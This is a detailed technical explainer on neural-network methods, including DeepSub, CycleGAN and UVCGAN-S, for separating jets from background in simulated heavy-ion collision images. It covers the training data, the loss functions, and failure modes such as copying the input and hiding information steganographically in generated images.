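Like the Area Method, all these networks correct only a jet's pT, not its internal structure. Much of the difference between quenched and ordinary jets lies in their soft particles. According to the survey *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), the background obscures much of this information, and subtraction can destroy more of it.

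In *Deep Image Reconstruction for Background Subtraction in Heavy-Ion Collisions*, Qureshi and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli (2025) therefore trained a network, DeepSub, to clean the whole image. DeepSub takes a 128 × 128-pixel image of a simulated lead-lead collision, where each pixel's brightness is the total pT of the particles that land there. It returns an image of the same size that should contain only the jets. DeepSub has the same purpose as UVCGAN-S, but it learns from matched pairs of images with and without background.

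DeepSub is a Swin Transformer, a type of network designed for ordinary photographs. A small filter first converts each pixel and its eight neighbours into a list of 180 numbers that describe the local pattern. Then 36 layers, in six blocks, refine these lists through attention. Within each window of 8 × 8 pixels, a layer calculates how relevant every pixel is to every other and updates each pixel's list with a weighted mixture of the rest. The windows shift between layers, so information gradually spreads across the image. A final filter converts the lists back into single pixel values. Comparing every pixel in the image with every other would require about 268 million calculations, but the windows reduce this to about one million.

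The training set consists of 360,000 pairs. The jets come from JEWEL, this time with recoil, and the background consists of about 15,000 random particles per collision. Training minimizes the squared difference between the output and the correct image, averaged over the pixels. This favors intermediate values when a pixel's source is uncertain. If a 2 GeV pixel is equally likely to be all jet or all background, the output with the smallest expected squared error is 1 GeV, which is wrong in either case. Such errors tend to cancel in a sum over many pixels, but they can blur fine detail.

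Qureshi and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli compared DeepSub with ICS on jets above 100 GeV, using the maximum distances of 0.2 and 0.1 that Berta and colleagues preferred. Between 200 and 800 GeV, DeepSub reproduced the number of jets at each pT to within 1%, while the ICS count was up to 10% too high. The differences were much larger for the jets' internal structure. ICS found a third to a half of the correct number of jets with masses between 20 and 60 GeV, while DeepSub's count was within 5%. At the lowest masses, DeepSub's count was about 40% too high and the ICS count was too high by as much as a factor of ten. ICS also made jets too narrow, which suggests that it removed real soft particles far from the core.

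DeepSub was also faster. It processed 80,000 collisions in 3 minutes on one graphics processor, while ICS took about 20 minutes on 32 processor cores.

A network could achieve these results by learning features specific to JEWEL, so Qureshi and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli also tested DeepSub on jets from CoLBT-hydro, a quite different simulation that was not used in training. For the two measures of internal structure they report, the output was again within 5% of the truth except in the tails of the distributions. This is the best evidence so far that a supervised network can remain accurate under a new model of quenching.

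However, the test changed the jets but not the background model, which is unusually regular. The number of background particles varies by less than 1% between collisions, compared with 11% in the simulation by Haake and Loizides. The flow pattern also has the same orientation in every collision. DeepSub could come to rely on both regularities, which real collisions lack. The simulation also leaves out the detector, and all the jets are well above the range of 14 to 50 GeV in which Go and colleagues tested UVCGAN-S. The comparisons are between whole distributions of jets, so they do not show how accurately DeepSub reconstructs individual jets.

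Physicists still use the older methods to measure jets' internal structure. *Probing jet quenching via the correlation of groomed jet substructure observables* (2026), a study of real lead-lead collisions, removes the background with constituent subtraction. *Deep learning for jet modification in the presence of the QGP background* (2025) uses a network to estimate how much energy each jet has lost, but still subtracts the background with the conventional method.

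### The case for and against supervision

A supervised network is trained to minimize the error that physicists care about, and they can measure that error on simulated jets kept out of the training. The network can learn to predict any quantity that the simulation records, including the jet's pT before it reached the detector. In the simulation by Go and colleagues, the calorimeters typically register 20–30% less pT than the particles in the jet had. UVCGAN-S returns an image at the calorimeter level, so physicists still have to correct for this loss separately. A supervised network could learn to remove the background and correct for the loss at once, though it would then also depend on the simulation of the detector.

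Real collisions do not come in matched pairs, but Haake and Loizides proposed making such pairs by adding real jets from proton-proton collisions to real heavy-ion background. This method would not rely on PYTHIA or an artificial background, and the only thing still missing would be real quenched jets.

Unpaired training could use real gold-gold images, which contain quenched jets. But the separate jet images for UVCGAN-S come from PYTHIA, so the network might mistake the soft particles of a quenched jet for background, as the supervised networks did. Go and colleagues tested for this with jets from JEWEL, but they compared UVCGAN-S only with the Area Method and ICS, not with DeepSub or any other supervised network.

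## Preparing the three collections of images

UVCGAN-S trains on jet images, background images, and mixed images made by adding one of each. Go and colleagues took the images from simulations that the sPHENIX collaboration provided. A jet image starts as a proton-proton collision simulated in PYTHIA, and a background image starts as a gold-gold collision simulated in HIJING, a standard program for heavy-ion background. A third program, GEANT4, then simulates how the particles from each collision pass through the detector. The energies they deposit in the calorimeters become the pixel values.

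### Simulating the particles

Most proton-proton collisions contain no strong jet, so physicists set a minimum for the hard scattering in PYTHIA 8. Go (2025) gives 30 GeV in *Advancing Jet Physics in Heavy Ion Collisions with Generative AI* for p̂T, the transverse momentum with which the two struck quarks or gluons fly apart. The paper applies the 30 GeV minimum to the jet instead. The two minimums differ slightly because a quark can radiate energy outside its jet's circle. The calorimeters miss some of a jet's energy, so most of these jets appear in the images with a pT of 20 to 50 GeV. An image often contains two jets because the two quarks or gluons leave in opposite directions.

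HIJING treats a gold-gold collision as many collisions between individual protons and neutrons, here at 200 GeV per pair. Most of these are soft, but a few are hard enough to produce weak jets, called minijets. The background images therefore contain some minijets, which count as background in training.

Go and colleagues use only the most central 10% of collisions. HIJING records the exact distance between the centres of the two nuclei, so central collisions are easy to select. In *Effectiveness of denoising diffusion probabilistic models for fast and high-fidelity whole-event simulation*, Torbunov, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate HIJING images of the same format. In their most central 10% of collisions, the centres were up to 4.88 femtometres apart. A gold nucleus has a radius of about 6.4 femtometres. Ranking real collisions by their activity gives a similar but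 not identical selection.

HIJING does not produce collective flow on its own, but physicists can add it to the simulated particles afterwards. The usual way is to move each particle from its original azimuth φ₀ to a nearby azimuth φ that satisfies

φ₀ = φ + v₂ sin 2(φ − ψ).

If the particles were evenly spread before the move, their density afterward is proportional to dφ₀/dφ = 1 + 2v₂ cos 2(φ − ψ), which is the flow pattern described earlier. With v₂ = 0.03, no particle moves more than 0.03 radians, which is less than a third of the width of a tower.

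### From particles to pixels

GEANT4 follows each particle through the detector in small steps, along with the shower of new particles it sets off in the calorimeters. Torbunov and colleagues report that simulating one gold-gold collision this way takes about 40 minutes on a single processor core, including the HIJING step. At that rate, a single core would need about 75 years to produce the background images for UVCGAN-S.

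The simulation includes the detector's magnetic field, which bends the paths of charged particles. According to *Measurement of the transverse energy density in Au+Au collisions* (2025), an sPHENIX study of recorded collisions, charged particles with a pT below about 0.18 GeV curve too tightly to reach the calorimeters. Those with somewhat higher pT reach them at a shifted azimuth, which makes a jet look wider in the image than it was initially.

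GEANT4 does not reproduce the detector perfectly. When the sPHENIX collaboration measured pairs of photons from decaying particles called neutral pions, the simulated energies were too precise. The collaboration had to blur them by 11.9% to match the real data.

The next step combines the three calorimeter layers. Each electromagnetic tower covers 0.025 by 0.025 in η and φ, while each inner or outer hadronic tower covers 0.1 by 0.1. Each pixel is therefore the sum of 16 electromagnetic towers, one inner hadronic tower and one outer hadronic tower. This reduces 27,648 readings to the 1,536 pixels of the 24 by 64 image.

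This gives the network a small, simple input, but it discards fine detail from the electromagnetic calorimeter. Two photons 0.05 apart can leave separate peaks there but often end up in the same pixel. It also discards information about depth. A photon deposits nearly all its energy in the electromagnetic calorimeter, but a little under half of the hadrons pass through that layer without hitting a nucleus and deposit most of their energy farther out. Adding up the layers can make a 3 GeV photon and a 3 GeV hadron look the same.

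The images also contain no data from the tracking system. With tracks, the network could count charged particles, the input that made the supervised networks of Mengel and colleagues accurate. But calorimeters also detect neutral particles, which leave no tracks.

### Adding a jet to a background

To make a mixed image, the team adds the energies of a jet image and a background image, tower by tower. Here is an invented example with nine towers, in GeV:

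| Jet | Background | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.6, 1.2, 0.4 |
| 0.2, 6.0, 0.9 | 1.1, 0.5, 0.7 | 1.3, 6.5, 1.6 |
| 0.0, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.3, 1.3, 1.3 |

Three towers in the mixed image each have 1.3 GeV, but the jet contributed 0.2 GeV to one, 0.5 GeV to another and 0.1 GeV to the third. The network has to use the surrounding pattern to distinguish them. The tower with 6.5 GeV is easier, because background alone rarely produces so much energy in one tower.

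Addition is a good approximation because a calorimeter tower's signal is roughly proportional to the energy deposited in it. Physicists at sPHENIX also add the tower energies of simulated PYTHIA jets to those of recorded gold-gold collisions, as described in *Underlying event characterization in 200 GeV Au+Au collisions for jet measurements* (Kimelman, 2024).

Adding separate jet and background images is less exact for very small deposits, because sPHENIX discards readings below a threshold to suppress electronic noise. If a jet and the background each leave slightly less than the threshold in a tower, a real detector registers their sum, but two separately processed images would both have a zero there.

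Adding the jet to the background also makes the two independent. The jet does not lose energy or drag plasma along, and its strength does not depend on how much plasma it would have crossed.

### Three collections without matches

The training set has 985,791 background images, 635,582 jet images and 633,000 mixed images. These counts come from the paper's appendix and do not match the main text, which gives a round figure of 1,000,000 unpaired images. The team also reserved 200,000 mixed images for validation and testing, and kept the jet and background that went into each.

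In unpaired training, the program draws images from each collection independently and at random. When it draws the mixed image in the example above, it also draws a jet image and a background image, but almost certainly not the two that went into the mixture. Even if the right jet is in the jet collection, the chance of drawing it is 1 in 635,582, and nothing would identify it as the right one. The program therefore can't compare the network's output for that image with the correct answer, tower by tower. It can only check whether the separated images look like typical members of the jet and background collections, and whether they recombine into the mixed image.

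One term in the training does use correct answers. A randomly drawn jet image is added to a randomly drawn background image, and the network is trained to split the sum by comparing its output with the two originals. This requires only separate collections of jets and backgrounds, not matched data, and it provides no correct answers for the 633,000 images in the mixed collection. But it makes the training closer to supervised training than the word "unsupervised" suggests.

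The advantage of keeping the collections separate is that an experiment could, in principle, fill each of them with recorded collisions.

### Compressing the energy scale

Before an image enters the network, the team replaces the energy in each tower with

x = log(raw + 0.1),

where raw is the energy in GeV. With natural logarithms, an empty tower becomes −2.30, a typical background tower of 0.65 GeV becomes −0.29, and a tower of 6.5 GeV becomes 1.89. On the new scale, the step from an empty tower to a typical one is about as large as the step from a typical tower to one with ten times the energy.

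Without this change, a few bright towers would dominate the training, such as the one in the example above that holds 6 of the jet's 8 GeV. Missing a 0.65 GeV tower completely counts as much as a 10% error in a 6.5 GeV tower on the raw scale, but about 21 times as much on the logarithmic scale. Training therefore strongly pushes the network to get the weak towers right, and these make up most of the image and much of the outer part of a jet.

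The 0.1 is necessary because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but its size also matters. Torbunov and colleagues instead raised every value below 0.001 GeV to 0.001, so on their scale the step from an empty tower to a 0.65 GeV tower is almost three times as large as the step from 0.65 to 6.5 GeV. Adding 0.1 makes the differences among nearly empty towers much smaller, which helps with jet images because most of their towers are empty or nearly so.

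The disadvantage is that the same error on the logarithmic scale is larger in GeV for towers with more energy. An error of 0.05 in x changes a 0.65 GeV tower by only 0.04 GeV but a 20 GeV tower by about 1 GeV, which matters for the jet's pT. The network also has to learn a more complicated rule for addition, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Go and colleagues nevertheless found that the scaling improved the separation, though they do not say by how much. Torbunov and colleagues also got better results with logarithms, for two different kinds of network.

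### Collisions missing from the training

All the backgrounds come from central gold-gold collisions. These are the hardest case, so they test the method well, but a network trained on them would not necessarily work on other collisions. In the slides by Go, simulated collisions in the 40–50% centrality range have a total tower energy of roughly 100 to 400 GeV, compared with 800 to 1,400 GeV for central ones. Torbunov and colleagues trained a separate network for each range because the images differ so much. Physicists who want to see how quenching changes with centrality might therefore have to train and test several versions of UVCGAN-S.

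Every mixed image also contains a hard scattering, whereas most real gold-gold collisions have no jet this strong. A network trained only on images that contain a jet might mistake a chance cluster of background for a jet in an image that has none. The published tests count fake jets, but only in images that also contain real ones. Running the network on images of pure background would directly measure how often this happens. Physicists could also select collisions that seem to contain a jet before using the network, but some chance clusters would pass that selection too.

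The 30 GeV threshold causes a similar gap at low pT. The training images contain few jets measured well below 20 GeV, and most of those come from harder scatterings that happened to leave little energy in the calorimeters or in the jet's circle, so they may not be typical of weak jets.

The background is only as realistic as HIJING, but its total energy is about right. The sPHENIX study of recorded collisions found about 3.5 GeV of transverse energy per unit of η for each pair of participating protons or neutrons in the most central collisions. With about 175 pairs and typical detector losses, that gives roughly 1,200 GeV over the whole image, which is within the range of the simulated collisions.

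But another program in that study, AMPT, came closest of the three to the measured energy across all centralities. AMPT starts from HIJING's quarks and gluons but also simulates how they scatter off one another and how the hadrons later scatter. The collaboration had to adjust the particle momenta from all three programs to match earlier measurements before using them to correct its data. Unlike the Area Method, UVCGAN-S learns from the simulation what typical bumps and dips in the background look like, so if real ones are larger or have different shapes, it could mistake some of them for parts of a jet.

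## Why ordinary image translation copies its input

The usual tool for learning from unmatched collections of images is CycleGAN, which researchers at Berkeley introduced in 2017 for jobs such as turning photographs of horses into zebras. Jet separation can be set up the same way, with jets alone in one collection and jets in background in the other. Go and colleagues tried this before they designed UVCGAN-S, but many of the networks they trained returned the image they received, background included.

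### A generator and a discriminator

CycleGAN combines two generative adversarial networks, or GANs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN as a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator, G, produces images, in the original version from a list of random numbers, z. The discriminator, D, takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training collection rather than the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

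Both networks train on the same quantity,

V = mean of log D(x) over real images x + mean of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z.

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than give every image 0.5, V falls to −1.39, the lowest value possible against an ideal discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator reaches this minimum only when its images have the same distribution as the real ones.

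*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the discriminator learns by ordinary supervised training with two classes, real and fake. Nobody has to label images by hand, because each image's source determines its class.

In practice the program alternates between training the two networks, and neither should get too far ahead. If the discriminator easily recognizes every fake, it gives the generator little guidance, because log(1 − D) is almost flat when D is close to 0. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this by having the generator maximize log D instead. If the generator gets too far ahead, it can produce the same few images, which the discriminator accepts, whatever the input. This failure is called mode collapse.

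Even a GAN that trains well matches its collection of training images only approximately. In *Application of generative models for full-detector, whole-event simulated event generation*, Go, Torbunov and colleagues (2024) trained a GAN to turn random numbers into HIJING backgrounds. It generated each image in 0.42 milliseconds and reproduced the common tower energies well, but not how much the energies fluctuate within an event.

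### Translation in both directions

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, gave the generator an image to translate instead of random numbers. Their method, CycleGAN, uses two collections of images, A and B. The obvious way to apply it to jets is to put images of jets alone in A and images of jets mixed with background in B. The generator G_BA translates from B to A, so it should extract the jet, while G_AB translates from A to B and should add a background. Each collection has a discriminator, D_A or D_B.

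Three kinds of loss guide the training. A loss is a number that training tries to make small. The adversarial loss comes from the GAN. For the extractor it is

L_GAN = mean of log D_A(a) over jet images a + mean of log(1 − D_A(G_BA(b))) over mixed images b,

and there is a matching one for G_AB and D_B. As before, the discriminators try to raise these terms while the generators try to lower them.

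This loss rewards the extractor for producing something that looks like a jet, but it need not be the jet in that particular image. An extractor that answered every mixed image with a realistic jet from some other collision would satisfy D_A perfectly. Zhu and colleagues therefore added cycle consistency, the requirement that translating an image and then translating it back returns the original. They compare it to translating a sentence from English to French and back. The cycle loss is

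L_cycle = mean of ‖G_AB(G_BA(b)) − b‖₁ over mixed images b + mean of ‖G_BA(G_AB(a)) − a‖₁ over jet images a,

where ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels.

Zhu and colleagues tested how much each loss contributes by training networks to label the objects in street photographs, such as roads, cars and buildings. The network classified 58% of pixels correctly with both losses and 10% with the cycle loss alone. With the adversarial loss alone, it gave the same answer for every photograph, and reached 53% only because street scenes resemble one another. A supervised network trained on matched pairs reached 85%.

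The two losses still leave the generators some freedom. Suppose the extractor moved every jet halfway round the detector and the other generator moved it back. Jets are equally likely at any azimuth, so the extracted images would look normal and the round trip would return the original, but every jet would be in the wrong place. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) examines such alternative solutions and describes the problem as under-constrained. Zhu and colleagues ran into a milder version when they translated Monet's paintings into photographs, and daytime scenes often came out as sunsets. For that task they added an identity loss,

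L_idt = mean of ‖G_BA(a) − a‖₁ over jet images a + mean of ‖G_AB(b) − b‖₁ over mixed images b.

The identity loss penalizes each generator for changing an image that already belongs to its target collection. For example, an extractor that receives a jet without background should return the jet unchanged.

The total loss is

L_total = L_GAN + λ_cycle × L_cycle + λ_idt × L_idt,

where L_GAN now includes both directions and the two λ's are weights that the researcher chooses. Zhu and colleagues set λ_cycle to 10. They also replaced the logarithms in the adversarial loss with squares, which made training more stable. In that version the generator's loss is (D − 1)², where D is the discriminator's score for the generated image.

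### Why copying beats extraction

Cycle consistency suits collections whose images correspond one to one. The Brookhaven group had good reason to keep it, since a scientific image should not change arbitrarily in translation. *UVCGAN* (Torbunov, Huang and colleagues, 2022) improved CycleGAN's generators without relaxing the requirement, and Go and colleagues built on the next version, *UVCGAN v2* (2023).

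But jets and mixed images do not correspond one to one, because the same jet could appear in many different backgrounds. Once the extractor has removed the background, the other generator has to restore it without any information about which one it was.

A toy image with four towers shows the consequences. The energies are in GeV:

- jet: 0.0, 6.0, 1.0, 0.0
- background: 1.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.1
- mixed image: 1.2, 6.5, 1.8, 0.1

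The background averages 0.65 GeV per tower, as in the earlier examples. Here are three ways in which the two generators could handle the mixed image:

| Method | Extracted image | After the return trip | Cycle loss (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the jet, then add the average background | 0.0, 6.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.65, 6.65, 1.65, 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Extract the jet, then add an invented background | 0.0, 6.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.5, 6.1, 2.2, 0.8 | 2.2 |
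| Copy the input both times | 1.2, 6.5, 1.8, 0.1 | 1.2, 6.5, 1.8, 0.1 | 0 |

In the first row the extraction is perfect, yet the cycle loss is 0.55 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.55 = 1.4 GeV, and no other constant background would do better. The result is also too smooth to pass as a real mixed image, so D_B would penalize it. In the second row the other generator adds a background with realistic bumps and dips but puts them in the wrong towers, which raises the cycle loss to 2.2 GeV. Copying has no cycle loss and no identity loss, since the identity loss explicitly rewards copying.

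At 0.35 GeV per tower, as in the first row, a full image of 1,536 towers would have a cycle loss of about 540 GeV, many times the energy of the jet. The real training compares logarithms of the energies, which changes these numbers, but copying still gives a loss of zero.

Only the adversarial loss penalizes copying. D_A can easily reject a mixed image because it does not look like a jet alone, and D_B can easily reject a bare jet. With the squared version of the loss, each rejection adds at most about 1, for a total of about 2. For the second row, if both discriminators are completely undecided and the cycle loss is averaged over the four towers, the adversarial losses are 0.25 each and the cycle loss is 10 × 0.55 = 5.5, for a total of 6. Copying therefore has a much lower loss, even though it leaves all 2.6 GeV of background in the jet image, an error that no term in the loss measures directly.

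If λ_cycle were 2 instead of 10, extraction would have a loss of 1.6, lower than the loss from copying. But a lower weight also weakens the only term that ties each output to its own input, so the extractor could more easily return a realistic jet that isn't in the image.

These totals compare finished solutions, but training also has to get from one to the other in small steps. Go and colleagues describe copying as a natural local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse. This is plausible because removing a little of the background hardly improves the adversarial loss while the image still has hundreds of GeV too much energy, but losing any detail that the other generator cannot restore immediately adds to the cycle loss. Zhu and colleagues saw similar behaviour when their network barely changed pictures of dogs that it was meant to turn into cats, though they suspected that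 the generator's design was the cause.

### Background hidden in the extracted jet

Some of the networks that Go and colleagues trained seemed to extract jets, but their cycle loss was lower than the toy example suggests is possible. This was because the extracted images still contained faint patterns that encoded information about the background, which the other generator could use.

In the toy image, the extractor could return

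0.0012, 6.0005, 1.0008, 0.0001

instead of the exact jet. To a physicist this is the correct answer, since no tower is off by more than 0.0012 GeV. But the last two digits of each number are the background energy divided by 1,000. If the other generator multiplies them by 1,000 and adds them back, it recovers the mixed image exactly, and the cycle loss is zero. Real networks do not work with decimal digits, but training can lead two generators to a code with the same effect, because any such code lowers the cycle loss.

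Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (steganography is hiding one message inside another), discovered this in a CycleGAN that translated between aerial photographs and street maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, but the dots reappeared in the right places when the network translated the map back into a photograph. As with jets, this happens because many photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to a single map.

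Chu and colleagues then altered the generated maps to find out where the information about the photograph was. Random noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little to see, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Smoother noise, which varied little from pixel to pixel, had hardly any effect. Most of the information was therefore in faint differences between neighbouring pixels, not in the visible map. They could also obtain any photograph they chose by adding the right faint pattern to almost any map. The pattern needed became fainter as training went on, so the second generator was also adapting to the code.

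*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the hidden signal among cases where a network meets its training objective as written without doing what its designers intended.

For jets, the traces themselves may be too faint to matter. The larger problem is that the cycle loss no longer shows whether the separation is correct. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) describes a case with video-game images where CycleGAN labeled a car as part building and part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly. Similarly, an extractor could discard a real 1 GeV fragment of a jet, encode it along with the background, and still have a cycle loss near zero.

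### A narrow range of discriminator strength

An ideal discriminator would detect the hidden pattern, because real jet images do not contain it. Bashkirova and colleagues point out that this is difficult in unpaired training because the discriminator never receives a real and a generated version of the same content. It therefore cannot check whether a particular tower should hold 0.0000 GeV or 0.0012 GeV. It can only learn that values like 0.0012 GeV are slightly unusual for jet images in general.

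Go and colleagues conclude that the discriminator for jets must be neither too weak nor too strong. If it is too weak, it accepts images with obvious background left in them, so training doesn't push the extractor to remove it. If it is too strong, it also detects the faint traces. The generators then cannot produce a convincing jet while keeping the cycle loss low, and copying becomes the best solution again.

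They offer this only as a likely explanation and do not report how large the traces were or what fraction of their networks failed. But one of their results supports it: with deeper discriminators, the ordinary CycleGAN failed completely, while UVCGAN-S separated jets from background better than before. If the ordinary CycleGAN had been learning to extract jets, deeper discriminators should have helped it too.

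A discriminator's strength depends on more than its size. Go and colleagues also had to balance the weight of the cycle loss and the gradient penalty, a term that limits how much a slight change in the image can change the discriminator's score. A large penalty makes faint traces harder for the discriminator to detect.

The right balance also depends on the data. A glancing collision has less background to encode than a central one, and a detector with finer towers has more pixels to encode it in. According to Li's slides, each new dataset, centrality range or detector would require tuning from scratch. Tuning on simulated images is slow but possible, because physicists can compare each trained network's output with the true jets and keep the best settings. In recorded collisions the true jets are unknown, and a low total loss does not show whether a network has extracted the jets, copied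 its input or encoded the background.

### How to recognize the two failures

Copying is easy to notice. The extracted image of a central collision should contain a few tens of GeV, but a copy contains around 1,000 GeV, and subtracting it from the input leaves almost nothing. During training, the cycle and identity losses fall close to zero while the discriminators still classify nearly every generated image correctly.

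A network can hide background in the extracted jets and still pass all these checks. The jets look right, their total energy is about right, and the cycle loss is low. For this pair of collections, though, a cycle loss near zero suggests hidden background, because a network that had discarded the background could not achieve it.

Chu and colleagues made the hidden signal visible by strongly increasing the local contrast of the generated maps, which revealed fine texture in areas that looked blank. A physicist can check jets in a similar way by plotting the extracted image on a scale that magnifies the nearly empty towers and comparing it with real jet images. If the images are simulated, the physicist can also subtract the true jet from the extracted image and check whether the remainder follows the pattern of the true background.

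A more direct test is to damage the extracted image slightly before translating it back. In the toy example, rounding every tower to the nearest 0.01 GeV does not affect the jet but erases the code, so the cycle loss rises from zero to at least 1.4 GeV. Chu and colleagues found that ordinary JPEG compression ruined the reconstructed photographs. Bashkirova and colleagues measured how much the reconstruction changes when they add noise to the translated image, and how much the reconstruction error grows when they replace every colour in that image with the nearest one that a real image of that kind could contain.

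They also used noise as a remedy, adding it to the translated images during training so that the generators could not rely on faint patterns. On the video-game images, this cut the growth in error from 27.4 to 9.2. The translations improved much less. Average accuracy across the kinds of object rose from 22.6% to 24.0%, compared with 40.4% for a supervised network.

For jets, noise alone would probably not be enough. It would block the code, but the cycle loss would still penalize a reconstruction without the background, and copying would again be the easiest way to supply it. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel, a second layer of pixels where the network could store the additional information openly. Go and colleagues adopted a similar solution by having the extractor return the background as a second image.

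## Splitting the output into jet and background

Go and colleagues designed a generator that turns a mixed image into two images, one of the background and one of the jet. Together, these contain the information needed to reconstruct the mixed image in the reverse step, so the network can reach a low cycle loss without copying its input or hiding encoded information in the jet image.

The Brookhaven team calls the design a Stratified CycleGAN because collection A now has two layers, or strata, of background images (A₀) and jet images (A₁). Collection B still contains the mixed images. UVCGAN-S is the team's version for calorimeter images, with generators taken from *UVCGAN v2*. The design requires pure background images, which an ordinary CycleGAN would not use, but these are easy to get because most heavy-ion collisions contain no strong jet.

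### One mixed image, step by step

The four-tower example from the previous section had a background of 1.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 GeV and a jet of 0.0, 6.0, 1.0 and 0.0 GeV. Together they make a mixed image of 1.2, 6.5, 1.8 and 0.1 GeV. The generator G_BA, or splitter, receives only the mixed image. It returns an image with two channels, much as a colour photograph has separate layers for red, green and blue. Suppose that partway through training the channels are

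- background: 1.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1
- jet: 0.0, 5.8, 1.3, 0.0

The background channel goes to the discriminator D_A0, which tests whether it could have come from the background collection. The jet channel goes to D_A1, which does the same with the jet collection. Both channels also go to the other generator, G_AB (the combiner), which merges them into one image. If the combiner has learned to add, it returns the original mixed image and the cycle loss is zero.

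Training also runs the loop starting from a separate background and jet, which the program picks at random. The combiner merges them, and a third discriminator, D_B, checks whether the result could have come from the mixed collection. The splitter then separates the merged image, and the program compares the two parts with the originals.

In the example, the cycle loss is zero although the split is slightly wrong. The splitter has assigned 0.2 GeV of the jet to the background in one tower and 0.3 GeV of the background to the jet in another. Any two channels that add up to the input have the same cycle loss, so this loss only ensures that no energy is lost or added. The choice among those splits depends on the discriminators, which favour splits where both parts look realistic, and on losses that compare the output with a known answer.

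The nearest equivalent of copying is to put the whole mixed image into the background channel and leave the jet channel empty. This also satisfies cycle consistency, but it no longer has the lowest total loss. With the squared adversarial loss from the earlier comparison, a correct split that the three discriminators cannot distinguish from real data has a total loss of 0.5. Copying has a total loss of 1.25 if D_A0 and D_A1 both classify their channels as fake, and about 0.9 if D_A0 does not detect the jet. In the ordinary CycleGAN, the total loss was 6 for extraction and 2 for copying.

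Because the combiner is trained, it may only approximate addition. Go and colleagues say only that the two channels sum to the input "within tolerance". They could have fixed the combiner as plain addition, but a trained one lets the same design handle mixtures that are not exact sums.

### The losses in symbols

Write a₀ for a background image, a₁ for a jet image and b for a mixed image. S₀(b) and S₁(b) are the background and jet that the splitter returns, and C(a₀, a₁) is the output of the combiner. There are three adversarial losses, one for each discriminator:

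L_GAN,0 = mean of f(D_A0(a₀)) + mean of g(D_A0(S₀(b))),

L_GAN,1 = mean of f(D_A1(a₁)) + mean of g(D_A1(S₁(b))),

L_GAN,B = mean of f(D_B(b)) + mean of g(D_B(C(a₀, a₁))).

The functions f and g set the form of the adversarial loss. In the original GAN they were log D and log(1 − D).

The cycle loss that starts from a mixed image is

L_cycle,B = mean of ‖C(S₀(b), S₁(b)) − b‖₁,

and the one that starts from a random background and a random jet is

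L_cycle,A = mean of ‖S₀(C(a₀, a₁)) − a₀‖₁ + mean of ‖S₁(C(a₀, a₁)) − a₁‖₁.

The splitter and the combiner each have an identity loss:

L_idt,S = mean of ‖S₀(a₀ + a₁) − a₀‖₁ + mean of ‖S₁(a₀ + a₁) − a₁‖₁,

L_idt,C = mean of ‖C(b, 0) − b‖₁.

L_idt,C requires the combiner to leave an image unchanged when the jet is empty. Addition satisfies this requirement exactly, since b + 0 = b. Go and colleagues use a mixed image as the background input, which works because nearly all the energy in a mixed image is background, so the two kinds of image look alike.

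Both identity losses have to refer to energies in GeV, not the logarithms that the networks receive. On the logarithmic scale, an empty tower has the value −2.30, and an image of zeros would have 0.9 GeV in every tower.

The total is

L_total = ½(L_GAN,0 + L_GAN,1) + L_GAN,B + ½λ_cycle,B L_cycle,B + λ_cycle,A L_cycle,A + ½λ_idt,S L_idt,S + λ_idt,C L_idt,C.

The weight λ_cycle,B is 10. In L_cycle,A, the background part has a weight of 10 and the jet part a weight of 100. Each identity weight is half the corresponding cycle weight. Go and colleagues chose the weight of 100 to preserve the structure of the jets. A jet image is mostly empty towers, which are easy to get right, so the average error can be small even if the few non-empty ones are wrong.

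### The direction that still loses information

Splitting a mixed image loses nothing, but combining does. The combiner turns 3,072 numbers into 1,536, and L_cycle,A then requires the splitter to recover all 3,072. This is the problem without a unique solution from the beginning, and a hidden code would help with it. In the toy example, the combiner could return

1.200, 6.506, 1.801, 0.100,

where the last digit of each number is the jet's energy divided by 1,000. The splitter could read off the jet exactly. It would then have learned to decode the combiner's images, which is useless for a mixed image from a detector.

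Li presents the split as a design in which closing the cycle cannot rely on hidden information. This is true of the cycle that starts from a mixed image, but the cycle that starts from separate images could still hide a code in the mixed image it generates. Such a code is less likely than in an ordinary CycleGAN because jets and backgrounds look different enough for the splitter to recover most of the energy without one, D_B can learn to detect it, and L_idt,S trains the splitter on plain sums, which contain no code. The test images are also plain sums, so the published results cannot depend on a code.

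### How unsupervised is the training?

Although L_idt,S is called an identity loss, the splitter must separate the sum of a random background and a random jet, not return it unchanged. The program then compares the output with the two originals, as in supervised training on simulated mixtures. DeepSub was trained on 360,000 matched pairs, while the two collections for UVCGAN-S allow about 630 billion combinations.

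In the published tests, the mixed images are also sums of PYTHIA jets and HIJING backgrounds, so the examples with known answers follow the same distribution as the images that the network has to separate. The formulas imply that a splitter trained on L_idt,S alone would be a supervised solution to the whole task. Go and colleagues describe the loss differently, as a check of "consistent decomposition on controlled inputs" that stabilizes training while "maintaining the unsupervised nature of the approach".

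L_cycle,A has the same effect. Once the combiner has learned to add, C(a₀, a₁) equals a₀ + a₁, and L_cycle,A becomes identical to L_idt,S. The largest weight in the training, 100, therefore applies to a term that compares the splitter's jet with a known jet.

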